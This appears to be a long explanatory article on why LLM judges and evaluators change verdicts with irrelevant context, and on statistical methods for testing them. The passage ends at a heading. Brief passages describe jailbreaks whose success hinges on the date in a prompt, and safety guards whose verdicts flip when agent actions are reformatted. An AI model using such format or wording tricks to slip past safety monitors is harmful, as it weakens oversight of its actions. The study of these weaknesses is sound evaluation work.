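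Setting the temperature to zero removes much more of the variation in some judges than in others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions, and on one of them the flip rate was 50%. The paper suggests batching and rounding as likely causes but doesn't test them, because customers of a hosted model can't see or control the batch. Zahran and colleagues did control batch size in their benchmark experiment, and found that changing it flipped about as many answers as changing the date by one day.

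Batching, like a change of date, probably affects judges more when they write out their reasoning, because later steps build on any early difference. In *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) ran judges ten times per condition at a temperature of 0.01, which leaves little room for random choice. When Gemma 3 27B graded single answers to difficult exam questions, its consistency score was 0.98 if it answered directly and 0.91 if it reasoned first. The study didn't isolate batching, so the cause of the remaining variation is uncertain.

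There is no reason to expect rounding to favour "pass" over "fail", so in the shop, batching should change which borderline replies pass without changing the pass rate much. This variation would normally count as rerun noise, but it will look like an effect of the status line if someone runs all the Friday prompts at a busy hour and all the Tuesday prompts at a quiet one.

### The provider's load at that hour

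Server load can also change a recorded verdict by making the answer late. *Late but Valuable* (2026) compared a model's answers when the server handled 8 requests at once and when it handled 56. With reasoning turned on, the share of answers that were valid and on time fell from about 79% to 1.4%. Answers without reasoning always met the deadline, although their average delivery time rose from 2.6 to 14 seconds. Almost every answer was valid, including the late ones.

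The software around the evaluator determines what happens to a late verdict. Suppose the shop's software holds any reply that has no verdict after 20 seconds and sends it to staff. On a busy Friday, it might hold hundreds of correct replies, even if the evaluator would have passed every one. Unlike batching, this could only lower the pass rate. If the log records a missing verdict as a failure, the evaluator would also appear to have become stricter.

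It is harder to establish whether load affects the quality of the answers themselves. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff looked for regular changes in the performance of one fixed version of GPT-4o. They sent it the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, and collected 6,930 answers. The question gave four statements about how long two batteries could power two bulbs, only one of which was correct. The model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it correctly selected or left out. Its average score was 0.632 out of 1, with no overall rise or fall over the three months.

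The researchers averaged the ten scores at each time point and used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into waves of different lengths. They found six significant peaks, at periods of about 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. These waves together accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the average scores. The sum of the waves varied by 0.139 between its highest and lowest points, or about 14% of the scoring scale. Two ordinary times of the week would usually differ by less.

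There was no peak at exactly 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by proposing that the daily pattern differs between days of the week. If a daily wave with a frequency of 1 per day grows and shrinks over a week, the analysis should find peaks at

1 + 1/7 and 1 − 1/7 cycles per day,

which correspond to periods of 21 and 28 hours. The 21.0-hour peak fits this well. The 30.9-hour peak fits less well, which the researchers attribute to the limited resolution of their analysis.

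The published figures suggest that chance could explain much of the pattern. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so if the model's performance never changed, averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of about

0.260² / 10 ≈ 0.0068.

The six peaks have a combined power of 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the total variance, the total variance was about 0.0069, almost exactly what random variation between answers alone would produce. Random variation also creates some power at every frequency, and the 20.3% comes from adding up the highest peaks.

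The significance test is weak for a similar reason. For each frequency, the researchers set a threshold that pure noise would exceed 5% of the time. Six of the nearly 90 frequencies passed, but about four would be expected to pass by chance. A real weekly or daily pattern may still exist, but the data don't establish one as large as the headline figures imply.

Even a real pattern wouldn't show that server load was the cause. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that a provider under heavy load might send requests to a compressed version of the model, shorten prompts or limit the vocabulary the model chooses from. They didn't observe any of these measures and had no data on OpenAI's load. They propose repeating the test on models run on a researcher's own computers, where a pattern due to shared load should disappear.

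The study also provides little information about the size of any effect on verdicts. It used a single question, and GPT-4o was solving a problem, not judging someone else's work. The temperature was 1, where a small change in probabilities produces a small change in the average score. Many judges run at or near zero, where the same change usually has no effect but can reverse the verdict on a borderline item. As Li and colleagues explain, temperature changes how often a model picks each option but not which option is most likely. We therefore can't use the 0.139 swing in physics scores to work out what share of the shop's replies would pass at midnight and fail at noon.

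## Why irrelevant context changes verdicts

A new date flips answers in both directions, while an old date label or a series of earlier cases tends to move verdicts one way. Evaluators may overfit to context, which would explain the effects of labels and other people's opinions fairly well. But the effects of dates look more like random disturbance, and some flips occur only because software misread the answer. The weather and the queue count in the shop's status line probably affect verdicts more like dates than labels, although no published experiment appears to have tested either in an evaluator's prompt.

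### Overfitting to context

One interpretation is that the evaluator links a feature of the context to a verdict, though the link doesn't hold for the task. It would have either learned the link in training or inferred it from the prompt.

Suppose the shop trained its evaluator on old replies written by staff. On quiet days 90% of the replies were correct, but on busy days temporary workers helped out and only 70% were. The odds of a correct reply were therefore 9 to 1 on quiet days and 7 to 3 on busy ones. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, the difference is

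ln(9) − ln(7/3) ≈ 1.35.

An evaluator that always compared the refund correctly with the order record would gain nothing from the queue count. But one that sometimes misread the record would make fewer mistakes in training if it also lowered its log-odds of a pass when the queue was long. If the shop now has a model draft every reply, and the drafts are equally good on all days, queue length no longer predicts reply quality, but the evaluator still fails more replies on busy days.

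An evaluator can also learn a link between context and verdict from the prompt alone. If the prompt includes four example verdicts, and both failed replies happen to contain the word "rain", the evaluator may treat rain as a sign of failure even though nobody trained it on the shop's data.

Researchers often call this kind of error shortcut learning, and Marioriyad and colleagues use the term "shortcut biases" for judges' reliance on superficial cues. Shortcut learning differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits the accidents of its training set so closely that it does worse on new data from the same source. More training data reduces overfitting, and a test on held-back examples reveals it. Neither would help the shop, because the queue really did predict mistakes in the old replies. More old replies would strengthen the link, and the evaluator would score well on held-back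 ones, so the error would appear only when the source of the replies changed.

### Three rival explanations

An LLM judge may treat everything in its prompt as relevant because it was trained on human writing, and people usually mention things for a reason. Even if it has learned no link between rain and bad replies, it could reason that rain delays parcels and that a good reply would have mentioned the delay.

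Random disturbance is a simpler explanation, in which the meaning of the added words makes no difference. Any change of tokens slightly changes the numbers the model calculates, and that is enough to flip the verdict on a borderline item.

The context may also change only the style or format of the output, which then causes the parser, the software that reads the answer, to record a different verdict. This probably happened in Law's test of clock times.

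More than one of these explanations can apply to the same prompt. For example, a status line could slightly disturb the verdict on every borderline item and also make the evaluator slightly stricter overall.

### How a small shift flips verdicts

The flip rate alone can't separate these explanations, as a simple model shows. Let x be an item's log-odds of "pass". At temperature zero, the judge passes the item if x is above 0 and fails it otherwise. Suppose the items are spread evenly from −5 to 5, so each unit of log-odds contains 10% of them.

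- If the context adds 0.3 to every item, the items between −0.3 and 0 change from fail to pass. They make up 0.3 ÷ 10, or 3%, and all of them flip in the same direction.
- If the context adds 0.3 to a random half of the items and subtracts 0.3 from the rest, 1.5% change from fail to pass and 1.5% from pass to fail. The flip rate is again 3%, but the net shift is zero.

The 3% depends on how many items are borderline. With a clear rubric, each unit near zero might contain only 2% of the items, and the same shift would flip 0.6% of the verdicts.

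At temperature 1, each item passes with its own probability. A constant shift of 0.3 still raises the pass rate by about 3 points, but the excess flip rate is only about 0.15 points. Random shifts of the same size produce the same excess flip rate and no net change in the pass rate, so a tester would almost certainly miss them.

Real contexts may combine both kinds of shift. Suppose a context adds b to every item and also adds or subtracts a larger amount s at random. If each unit near zero contains a share k of the items, then ½k(s + b) flip upwards and ½k(s − b) flip downwards. The flip rate is ks and the net shift is kb, so

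net shift ÷ flip rate = b ÷ s.

When Weng and colleagues added administrative notes to a safety policy, 35 verdicts flipped from safe to unsafe and 8 flipped the other way. The net change toward unsafe was 27 of the 43 flips, so the common shift would be about 63% as large as the random one. Random shifts alone could produce the same counts only if there were about 4.4 times as many borderline records on the safe side as on the unsafe side. This can't be ruled out because the published results don't include the judges' probabilities.

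### What each explanation predicts

If a model has learned to link a particular cue to a particular verdict, that cue should move the probability of a pass in the same direction on every item, even where the verdict doesn't flip. Text with no usable meaning should have little effect, and models with similar training should respond similarly.

An LLM judge that treats everything in its prompt as relevant should still ignore meaningless text, but its reaction to meaningful text is harder to predict. Sun and rain might shift its verdicts in opposite directions, or any mention of the weather might shift them the same way. A credible statement that the weather is irrelevant should reduce the effect.

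If irrelevant context only disturbs the judge at random, a placebo text should flip as many verdicts as the real one, and verdicts should differ no more between sun and rain than between two wordings of "rain". Parser errors affect clear items as readily as borderline ones, because the parser is just as likely to fail on a long sentence whether or not the judge was sure.

| | Overfitting to context | Everything treated as relevant | Random disturbance | Format and parser |
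|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Same for a given cue | Depends on the use the judge finds for the cue | Both ways | Towards the verdict recorded for unreadable answers |
| Placebo text | Little effect | Little effect | Same effect as the real text | Same effect, if it changes the style as much |
| Sun or rain, empty or full queue | Different effects, often opposite | Opposite or the same | Like two wordings of one value | The same |
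| Borderline items | Most flips, but probabilities move on all items | Most flips | Nearly all flips | No more flips than clear items |
| Agreement between models | Same direction after similar training | Partial | Low, except where models share borderline items | Depends on the software |

The claim that LLM evaluators overfit to context can be tested only if someone predicts in advance how a particular context will change their verdicts. When version tags moved safety judges towards "unsafe", the researchers suggested afterwards that such tags make a policy seem stricter. If the verdicts had moved towards "safe", they could have suggested that the tags made the policy look approved.

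### Dates look like random disturbance

If each flip is equally likely to raise or lower the score, N flips change it by about √(2N/π) items on average. In the benchmark tests by Zahran and colleagues, two plausible dates typically flipped about 6.3 of 96 items. For that many flips, the formula gives an accuracy change of about 2.1 percentage points, and the median measured change was 2.3. For the model with 20.5% flips on a coding benchmark, the formula gives 3.7 points, and the measured change was 3.5. These changes are close to what one would expect if the dates had no general tendency to help or harm accuracy.

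These figures measure accuracy, though, which might not change even if the context made a judge favor one option. If a date made a model prefer option A, some of its answers would become right and others wrong, and the changes could cancel out.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues give two more reasons to doubt a learned link with particular dates. A date that raised a model's accuracy on one dataset was no more likely than chance to raise it on another. The dates that raised accuracy also differed between models from the same family, even though those models share a chat template and tokenizer.

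Zahran and colleagues also show that the outcomes that change are fragile. They collected 786 jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful output despite its safety training. All had succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B with 26 April 2026 in the prompt, and all succeeded again when rerun with that date. At each of eight other plausible dates, between 15% and 32% failed. More than half (54.3%) failed on at least one of these dates, but only 2.5% failed on all eight.

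If every jailbreak had been equally fragile and the dates had acted independently, at least 73% of the jailbreaks would have failed at least once. The failures were therefore concentrated in a fragile group. The researchers then tested safe prompts without selecting them by their outcome on one date. Models that don't reason first still answered 97% to 100% of the prompts they had answered at the baseline date. For the shop, testing only replies that the evaluator had once failed would make the status line's effect look larger than it is.

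Even when a model gives a reason that mentions the date, the date's exact characters may matter more than its meaning. When the Llama models refused to answer at implausible dates, they often questioned the date, in one case objecting that the current year was 3846. But the year's distance from the model's stated knowledge cutoff does not seem to be enough to explain the effect. When the researchers fixed the day at 14 July and tried years from 1 to 9999, no year lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same benchmark by more than 5.2 points, while the date in 3846 that their search had found lowered it by 36.5 points.

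The effects of rewording a rubric can look equally arbitrary. In two case studies, Weng and colleagues replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from" in a safety policy. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its verdict on one record from safe to unsafe, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on another from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues suggest that judges have memorised standard policies that pair certain verbs with certain verdicts. But the verdicts changed in opposite directions, so the two judges did not share the same pairing, and random disturbance explains both cases at least as well.

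The judges flipped on mostly different items across all the rewordings that preserved the policy's meaning. For every pair of judges, fewer than 20% of the items that flipped for either one flipped for both. If two judges each flipped a random 10% of items, that share would be about 5%. The low overlap is compatible with the finding by Lukassen and colleagues that different kinds of judge tend to flip on the same prompts, because models can be unsure about the same prompts while chance largely determines which verdicts flip in a single run.

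### Opposite values of the same cue

Testing both a favourable and an unfavourable text can separate the effect of mentioning something (presence) from the effect of what the text says about it (value). If f and u are the effects of the favourable and unfavourable texts, each compared with no added text, the effect of presence is (f + u)/2 and the effect of value is (f − u)/2. The first two rows below use results from Zheng and colleagues. The other two are averages over nine benchmarks in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), where judges scored answers from 1 to 10.

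| Added text | Favourable | Unfavourable | Presence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of success or failure elsewhere (share of less cautious choices) | +25.3 points | −24.6 points | +0.4 | 24.9 |
| Praise or criticism of the wrong product (its probability) | +19.2 points | +17.1 points | +18.2 | 1.1 |
| "92% of reviewers found this helpful" or "87% … unhelpful" (Llama-3.1-8B's score) | −0.46 | −1.56 | −1.01 | 0.55 |
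| Answer labelled "GPT-4" or "GPT-2" (Llama-3.1-8B's score) | +0.01 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.20 |

The effect of reporting success or failure depends almost entirely on which of the two is reported. All eight models made the less cautious choice less than 40% of the time after reports of failure and more than 58% of the time after reports of success. Random disturbance can't explain why all eight shifted in the same direction. The models either generally associated trouble elsewhere with caution, or treated the report as evidence because it was there.

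The mere presence of the product reviews explains nearly all of their effect. However, models don't seem to favour whatever the prompt mentions, because reviews of the right product didn't make the wrong one less likely. The wrong product's probability started at 9.1%, so it could have fallen, but it rose by 0.2 percentage points after praise of the right product and by 2.4 after criticism. None of the four explanations predicts that only the wrong product would benefit from being mentioned.

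The reviewer figures are also hard to explain by a simple learned association. A judge that had learned to trust majorities should raise its score when 92% of reviewers approve, but Llama-3.1-8B lowered it. The model may associate such claims with advertising, but researchers would have to state that explanation, too, before running the test.

Unfavourable cues had a more consistent effect. Averaged over seven types of cue, they lowered the scores of all seven judges that Xu and colleagues tested, by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. This agreement supports the idea that the effect comes from an association many models learn from similar data.

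In the shop's status line, which always contains a weather report, only the value part could make Friday's verdicts differ from Tuesday's.

Neutral text can also shift models' preferences. When Zheng and colleagues added passages that discussed remote and office work without taking a position, models' preference for remote work rose by 7.9 points, compared with 1.7 points for passages on unrelated subjects. Both kinds of passage changed the tokens, so the subject matter must have contributed to the difference.

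### Recognising a detail without ignoring it

If judges misuse irrelevant details because they think the details are relevant, they should fail to recognise them as irrelevant when asked. *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5, an older model, as it solved school mathematics problems. Adding a misleading sentence to the problems, such as a remark about how many shirts a seller ought to sell per day, reduced the model's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning from 77.8% to 55.2%.

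The researchers then took the problems that GPT-3.5 had solved without the irrelevant sentence but got wrong with it, and separately asked the model whether each one contained irrelevant information. The model correctly identified the sentence in 70% of these problems when it had reasoned step by step and in 76% when it had answered directly. The rate for the whole dataset was up to 75%, so the model recognised the sentence about as often in the problems it got wrong as it did overall.

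The result suggests that GPT-3.5 could identify what was relevant. However, the question implied that something might be irrelevant. When solving the problem normally, the model may have treated every sentence as relevant.

Zheng and colleagues describe a similar failure in a newer model. Its reasoning described a report about other workplaces as limited evidence, then used the report to justify the model's choice anyway. One would expect this from a model that tends to use everything in its prompt, but the researchers give it as an illustration and don't say how often it happens.

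### Parser errors

Errors in parsing a judge's answers can create or hide flips. In the rewording test by Weng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash often returned output that the parser couldn't read. Its excess flip rate was 7.6% when the researchers counted only readable verdicts, but 26.6% when they counted each unreadable one as a flip. The other three judges had no such failures, so parser errors can't explain their flips.

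Temkit's study of earlier cases shows that the measured effect can depend on the parser. The first version of the parser was more likely to detect "no" than "yes". Correcting it changed the overall effect size from −0.14 to −0.17, about a fifth, even though the models' answers hadn't changed. The corrected parser still couldn't read 7.1% of answers, and the rate was higher without a history (9.7%) than with one (6.3% to 7.4%). The effect size would have been about −0.03 if all the unread answers had counted against the effect, and −0.32 if they had all supported it.

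The parser can't be the whole explanation, because Temkit also read the probabilities of "yes" directly from two models, and these rose too, with the rise spread across the items. A common shift in log-odds would do this, whereas random disturbance would raise the probability on some items and lower it on others. Items that a model had answered the same way in every run without a history also moved, though less than half as much as the most uncertain ones.

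### Evidence from inside models and from training

Xu and colleagues looked for the effect of cues in judges' activations, the numbers a model calculates at each layer. They compared the activations for the same answer with and without a cue and extracted the typical difference, which is a direction in the space of possible activations. They then changed the activations without changing the prompt.

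Adding the direction for an unfavourable cue to a clean prompt lowered the score, much as the cue itself had. Subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score back close to normal. Random directions of the same strength had less than about a tenth of the effect. Directions from a different cue had 40% to 50% of the matching direction's effect, but 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of random ones. The judge therefore seems to represent each cue partly as something specific to that cue and partly as something general, such as "a reason to lower the score".

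Random disturbance would be unlikely to produce such an orderly pattern. But the researchers derived the directions only from examples where the cue had clearly moved the score the expected way, which makes the pattern look more orderly than it is. The result also doesn't show where the link came from. A judge that had learned to score unpopular answers lower and one that treated every detail as relevant could have the same directions in their activations.

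There is less evidence about the effect of training. *ToolRosetta* (2026) tested guards, models that check an AI agent's actions for safety, by presenting the same actions in different formats. One guard, TS-Guard, was trained on examples in JSON, a common data format. When the actions appeared as shell commands instead, its verdicts flipped 19 percentage points more often than with a placebo change, and its false alarm rate rose by 37.8 points. The verdicts of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general model, flipped no more often than with the placebo.

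A learned link between the familiar format and "safe" would produce such a large effect in one direction, and only in the specialised model. The effect also occurred on the benchmark closest to TS-Guard's training, where the guard caught 97% of unsafe actions in the original format, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. But TS-Guard may instead interpret shell commands poorly and label any it can't interpret as unsafe. The two models also differ in much more than their exposure to JSON.

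Alloula and colleagues found that learned associations can outweigh a written policy. When they changed a safety policy in ways that should have altered more than 15% of verdicts, judges changed only about 5%. When they also replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2 and removed all mention of safety, judges followed the changed policies more than twice as well. The word "unsafe" had apparently led judges to apply a standard learned in training. However, that standard concerns the content of the request rather than irrelevant context around it.

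Zahran and colleagues tested whether the date in a prompt could affect what a model learns. They fine-tuned models on the same 64 examples with different dates in the prompt and compared the gradients, which give the direction of the first change to a model's weights. For Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient under a typical random date had a similarity of 0.67 to the gradient under the baseline date, where 1 means the same direction. For one deliberately chosen date, the similarity was 0.19. The date therefore influenced what the model started to learn, but they found no difference in how the trained models behaved.

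None of these studies shows whether irrelevant context changes verdicts because evaluators learned to link it with certain outcomes during training. A direct test would train two copies of an evaluator on the same items, but mention long queues mostly alongside failures in one copy's data and at random in the other's. If only the first copy later changed its verdicts with queue length, the learned link would be the cause.

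### Human patterns and fatigue

Models learn from human writing, so they might copy human habits of judgment. For example, an evaluator that became less careful when its prompt contained "Friday 16:52" might be reproducing descriptions of tired office workers. This would be a special case of overfitting to context, in which the link between context and verdict comes from what people do or write about themselves.

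The evidence that models copy human biases is mixed. In one of the studies described earlier, both people and models preferred texts labelled as human-written, but in others people reacted to author labels or a sympathetic defendant and models mostly didn't. For an unusually close comparison, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the same six criminal cases that Polish lawyers and laypeople had judged. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, in either order. In half of the conditions, the model also rated the defendant's guilt after the first part.

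People gave higher ratings of guilt when the incriminating evidence came last, and giving an extra rating also influenced their final one. GPT-4o's final ratings also depended on the order of the evidence, but the extra rating changed them in a different pattern from people's. GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects to GPT-4o. A model can therefore share a general weakness with people but differ in the details, so a single effect in the same direction as people's is weak evidence that the model is imitating them.

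Bessis and colleagues didn't test fatigue. A model can't tire as a person does, because it carries nothing over between separate prompts. It could only imitate tiredness when a prompt contains words such as "end of a ten-hour shift", or become less accurate as a single conversation gets longer. Temkit's result gives little support to the second possibility, since five earlier cases had about the same effect as fifty.

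If an evaluator is imitating fatigue, it should get worse at telling correct refunds from incorrect ones as the stated hours of work increase, and recover when the prompt mentions a break. The same numbers should have no such effect when they describe something else, such as how long the warehouse has been open. A change in the pass rate alone would not be enough evidence, because an evaluator can become more lenient without becoming less careful.

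## Testing an evaluator by changing one detail at a time

A tester can check whether weather affects an evaluator's verdicts by sending it the same stored replies with and without a weather line and counting the verdicts that change. The tester also has to resend the unchanged prompt to measure how often verdicts change between identical runs. Two other versions of the prompt help explain the result. One replaces the weather line with a meaningless line of the same length, and the other includes a change that should alter the verdict. The evaluator's explanations are a poor substitute for these tests because they often omit what influenced the verdict.

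### Setting up the runs

The online shop could run the test as follows.

1. Draw 500 stored replies at random from recent traffic, with the order record for each.
2. Fix the model version, the temperature, the rubric and the program that reads the answers. Give every automatic field a constant value, including the date, and save the exact text sent to the model.
3. Decide how large an effect the shop can tolerate, and write it down.
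4. Send every version in the table below, in random order over the same hours, with a new conversation for each reply.
5. Store the raw answers as well as the recorded verdicts, and count unreadable answers separately.

| Version | Difference from the base prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None (no weather line) | Starting point |
| Base, sent again | None | Rerun noise |
| Weather | Adds "Weather: rain" | Effect of the line |
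| Weather, sent again | Adds "Weather: rain" | Rerun noise with the line |
| Placebo | Adds "Label: oval" | Effect of adding any short line |
| Relevant change | Order record says €50, not €60 | Response to something that matters |

Since the shop's live prompt always contains a weather report, the test also needs a version with "Weather: sun".

The random order keeps changes in a hosted model from being mistaken for an effect of the weather. When Weng and colleagues repeated their rewording test later, the excess flip rate of Gemini 3 Flash fell from 7.6% to 3.2%.

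A test can also change two details by accident. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge had to spot false answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and on false answers, was 14.5 points higher without the question, although the researchers had expected it to do worse. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the researchers couldn't tell which difference caused the rise.

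### Placebo text and a change that should matter

If the placebo line "Label: oval" changes as many verdicts as "Weather: rain", the evaluator is reacting to an extra line and not to the weather. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a study of models that adopt a wrong answer shown to them, one placebo is the letter after the last available option. On a question with options A to D, that letter is E, which looks like an answer but can't be one.

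Longer placebos are harder to write. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) tested models that read several candidate solutions before answering, with solutions to unrelated problems as the placebo. Accuracy was 16.4 points lower with the placebo than with no solutions. But 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched an answer in the unrelated solutions, so the models had probably copied from the placebo, and length alone doesn't explain the loss. Similarly, in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, agents given the background information for a different question had an accuracy of 20%, compared with 32% and 45% for two agents given no background information. The shop should therefore not use another customer's order record as a placebo.

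Even a meaningless label can change verdicts. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges compared two answers from the same model under irrelevant labels. Most judges shifted towards one answer, but Qwen2.5-7B shifted towards calling a tie. If the shop's evaluator can also return "unsure", the tester should count changes to that verdict separately.

Changing a relevant detail checks whether the test works. If the order record is edited to show a €50 refund, a reply that promises €60 should fail. If most such replies still pass, either the evaluator isn't checking the refund or the software isn't sending it the edited record. In both cases, stable verdicts in the weather test would be little evidence that the evaluator ignores irrelevant context.

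Lukassen and colleagues included a test of this kind in their bias tests, using versions of the better answer with nonsensical reasoning. The five LLM judges from 2026 responded correctly in 89% to 97% of cases, compared with only 62% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because nonsense is easy to notice, a record that says €59 would be a harder test of whether the evaluator reads the amount.

### Counting the changes in 500 replies

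Suppose that two runs of the base prompt disagree on 20 of the 500 replies, and so do two runs of the weather prompt. Adding the weather line changes 45 verdicts, 33 from pass to fail and 12 from fail to pass. Then

flip rate = 45/500 = 9%,

rerun noise = 20/500 = 4%,

excess flip rate = 9% − 4% = 5 points,

net shift = (33 − 12)/500 = 4.2 points towards "fail".

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether the net shift could be due to chance. It ignores the 455 replies whose verdict stayed the same. If the weather line had no effect, each of the 45 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

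(33 − 12)² / (33 + 12) = 441/45 = 9.8,

which gives a p-value of about 0.002. A split at least as uneven as 33 to 12 would therefore occur in about one test in 500 if the weather had no effect.

This formula is an approximation for large samples. When few verdicts change, testers can calculate the coin-toss probabilities directly. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a version called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to mid-p when the two classifiers it compares differ on fewer than 20 items. For the 33 to 12 split, the formula and mid-p both give about 0.002.

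If the 45 changes had split 23 to 22, the net shift would be only 0.2 points. McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.88, which is not significant, even though the flip rate would still be 9% and the excess still 5 points.

To test the excess, we apply the same method to a different pair of counts. Suppose 10 of the 500 replies changed both on the base rerun and with the weather line. Then 35 changed only with the weather line, and 10 changed only on the rerun. If the weather line had no effect, the weather run would be just another rerun, and the two counts should be about equal. The statistic is (35 − 10)²/45 = 13.9, with a p-value of about 0.0002. The 95% interval for the excess runs from 2.4 to 7.6 points. Lukassen and colleagues use a more general version of this test that randomly reassigns which of an item's answers counts as the rerun.

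The excess tends to be too low for an inconsistent judge, because noise can undo a change that the weather caused. Lukassen and colleagues give an example in which a detail would change 20 of 100 verdicts and noise reverses 10% of all verdicts. Noise turns 2 of the 20 back and changes 8 of the other 80, so the tester sees 26 changes. Subtracting the 10 from a rerun leaves 16, not 20. In general, if noise and the detail act independently and the judge repeats a share C of its verdicts,

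excess = (2C − 1) × the share of verdicts the detail changes.

For a judge that repeats only 70% of its verdicts, the excess is just 40% of the real effect.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran into this problem in *JudgeSense*, which tests how rewording the instructions affects 25 judges. They sent each item four times, twice with each wording. One setup of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a summary the same coherence score in 63.0% of identical reruns and in 62.8% of comparisons between wordings. More than a third of its scores changed with no rewording, so the 0.2-point difference doesn't show that the judge is stable.

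The researchers therefore disregard results from any judge that repeats fewer than 90% of its answers on a task. They chose this cutoff after a pilot in which one wrong setting made a judge so noisy that the effect of rewording disappeared. The cutoff raised the average loss of agreement on coherence scores from 15.8 to 18.1 points, but their main conclusions hold with or without it.

### Supporting a claim of no effect

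A high p-value doesn't show that the weather has no effect, because the test may have been too small to detect one. The smallest effect that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate, or 3.7 points in the shop's test. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated this minimum for each combination of judge and task. In 36 of the 87 combinations they considered readable, the estimated effect was below the minimum. They call such results "uninformative rather than null".

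Weng and colleagues give a formula for the number of items a test needs:

n ≥ [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / δ².

Here p₀ is the rerun noise, δ is the excess to detect, and p₁ = p₀ + δ. With 5% rerun noise, detecting an excess of 5 points takes about 185 items, and detecting an excess of 3 points takes 477. The formula treats the noise as already known. A tester who estimates the noise from one rerun per item needs more items. For the 5-point excess, that means about 310 items if half of the replies that change on a rerun also change with the weather line.

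To claim that the weather has no important effect, the shop should set a tolerable margin in advance and check that the whole interval lies below it. Lukassen and colleagues did this with a 5-point threshold for bias. They reported no bias if the 95% interval for the excess lay entirely below 5 points, and called the result unclear if the interval included 5 points.

Of 88 tests of decision models, 81 showed a statistically significant excess, but only 43 showed an excess clearly above 5 points. Solar Decide had the fewest biases of the eight models, but it changed about one in ten verdicts on plain reruns. This made its intervals so wide that seven of its twelve tests were unclear. A tester who counted only the biases might have chosen it as the safest model.

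The conclusion depends on the margin. If the shop can tolerate one extra changed verdict in 50, its margin is 2 points, and an interval from 2.4 to 7.6 shows that the weather matters too much. With a margin of 5 points, the same interval is inconclusive. With the 23 to 22 split, the 95% interval for the net shift runs from −2.4 to 2.8 points. A shop with a 3-point margin for the net shift could say that the weather barely affects its pass rate, but not that it barely affects the verdicts on individual replies. The stable F1 scores that Alloula and colleagues report likewise don't show that individual verdicts are stable.

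Showing that an effect is small can take more items than detecting a large one. If the weather has no effect and rerun noise is 4%, the shop needs about 800 replies to have an 80% chance that the whole interval falls below 2 points.

Even a perfect result has limits. If 1% of verdicts flipped, the chance of seeing no flips in 300 replies would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Finding no flips in 300 replies shows only that the flip rate is probably below about 1%, or about three of the 312 replies in the queue. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 replies without a flip. The limit applies only to replies like those in the sample.

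### Testing several fields

A typical prompt contains many fields to test, including the time, queue count, ticket number and software version. If the shop tests 20 fields separately and none has an effect, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05.

The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, or 0.0025. If it is lower, the tester compares the next with 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The weather line's p-value of 0.0017 would pass. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged fields. It suits a first screening, after which the shop can retest the flagged fields on new replies. Bellibatlu and colleagues use Holm for their four main conclusions and Benjamini–Hochberg for individual judges.

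Testing 20 fields on 500 replies gives 10,000 comparisons, but they are not independent, because the verdict on a borderline reply may flip under many of the fields. Bellibatlu and colleagues and Weng and colleagues both account for this by keeping all of an item's results together when they resample to calculate confidence intervals.

Changing one field at a time can also miss effects that need two fields. The pass rates below are invented.

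| | 4 replies waiting | 312 replies waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:05 | 80% | 79% |
| Friday 16:52 | 79% | 72% |

Starting from the quiet Tuesday, changing either field alone lowers the pass rate by one point, but changing both lowers it by eight. The six points beyond the sum of the separate effects are an interaction, meaning that the effect of one field depends on the value of the other.

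Five fields with two values each have 32 combinations, but the shop doesn't need a separate test for each. It can pick every field's value at random for each run, so that every run provides information about all five fields. Detecting an interaction still takes about four times as many runs as detecting a single field's average effect of the same size. The interaction in the table is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is twice that of a single field's average effect.

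The effect of changing a detail can depend on the rubric. Weng and colleagues repeated their rewording test with a second safety policy, and the excess flip rate rose from 1.1% to 6.1% for GPT-5.4-mini but fell from 3.6% to 0.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A good result with one rubric is therefore weak evidence of a good result with another, and the shop should repeat its test whenever it rewrites its rubric.

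### Oversampling borderline replies

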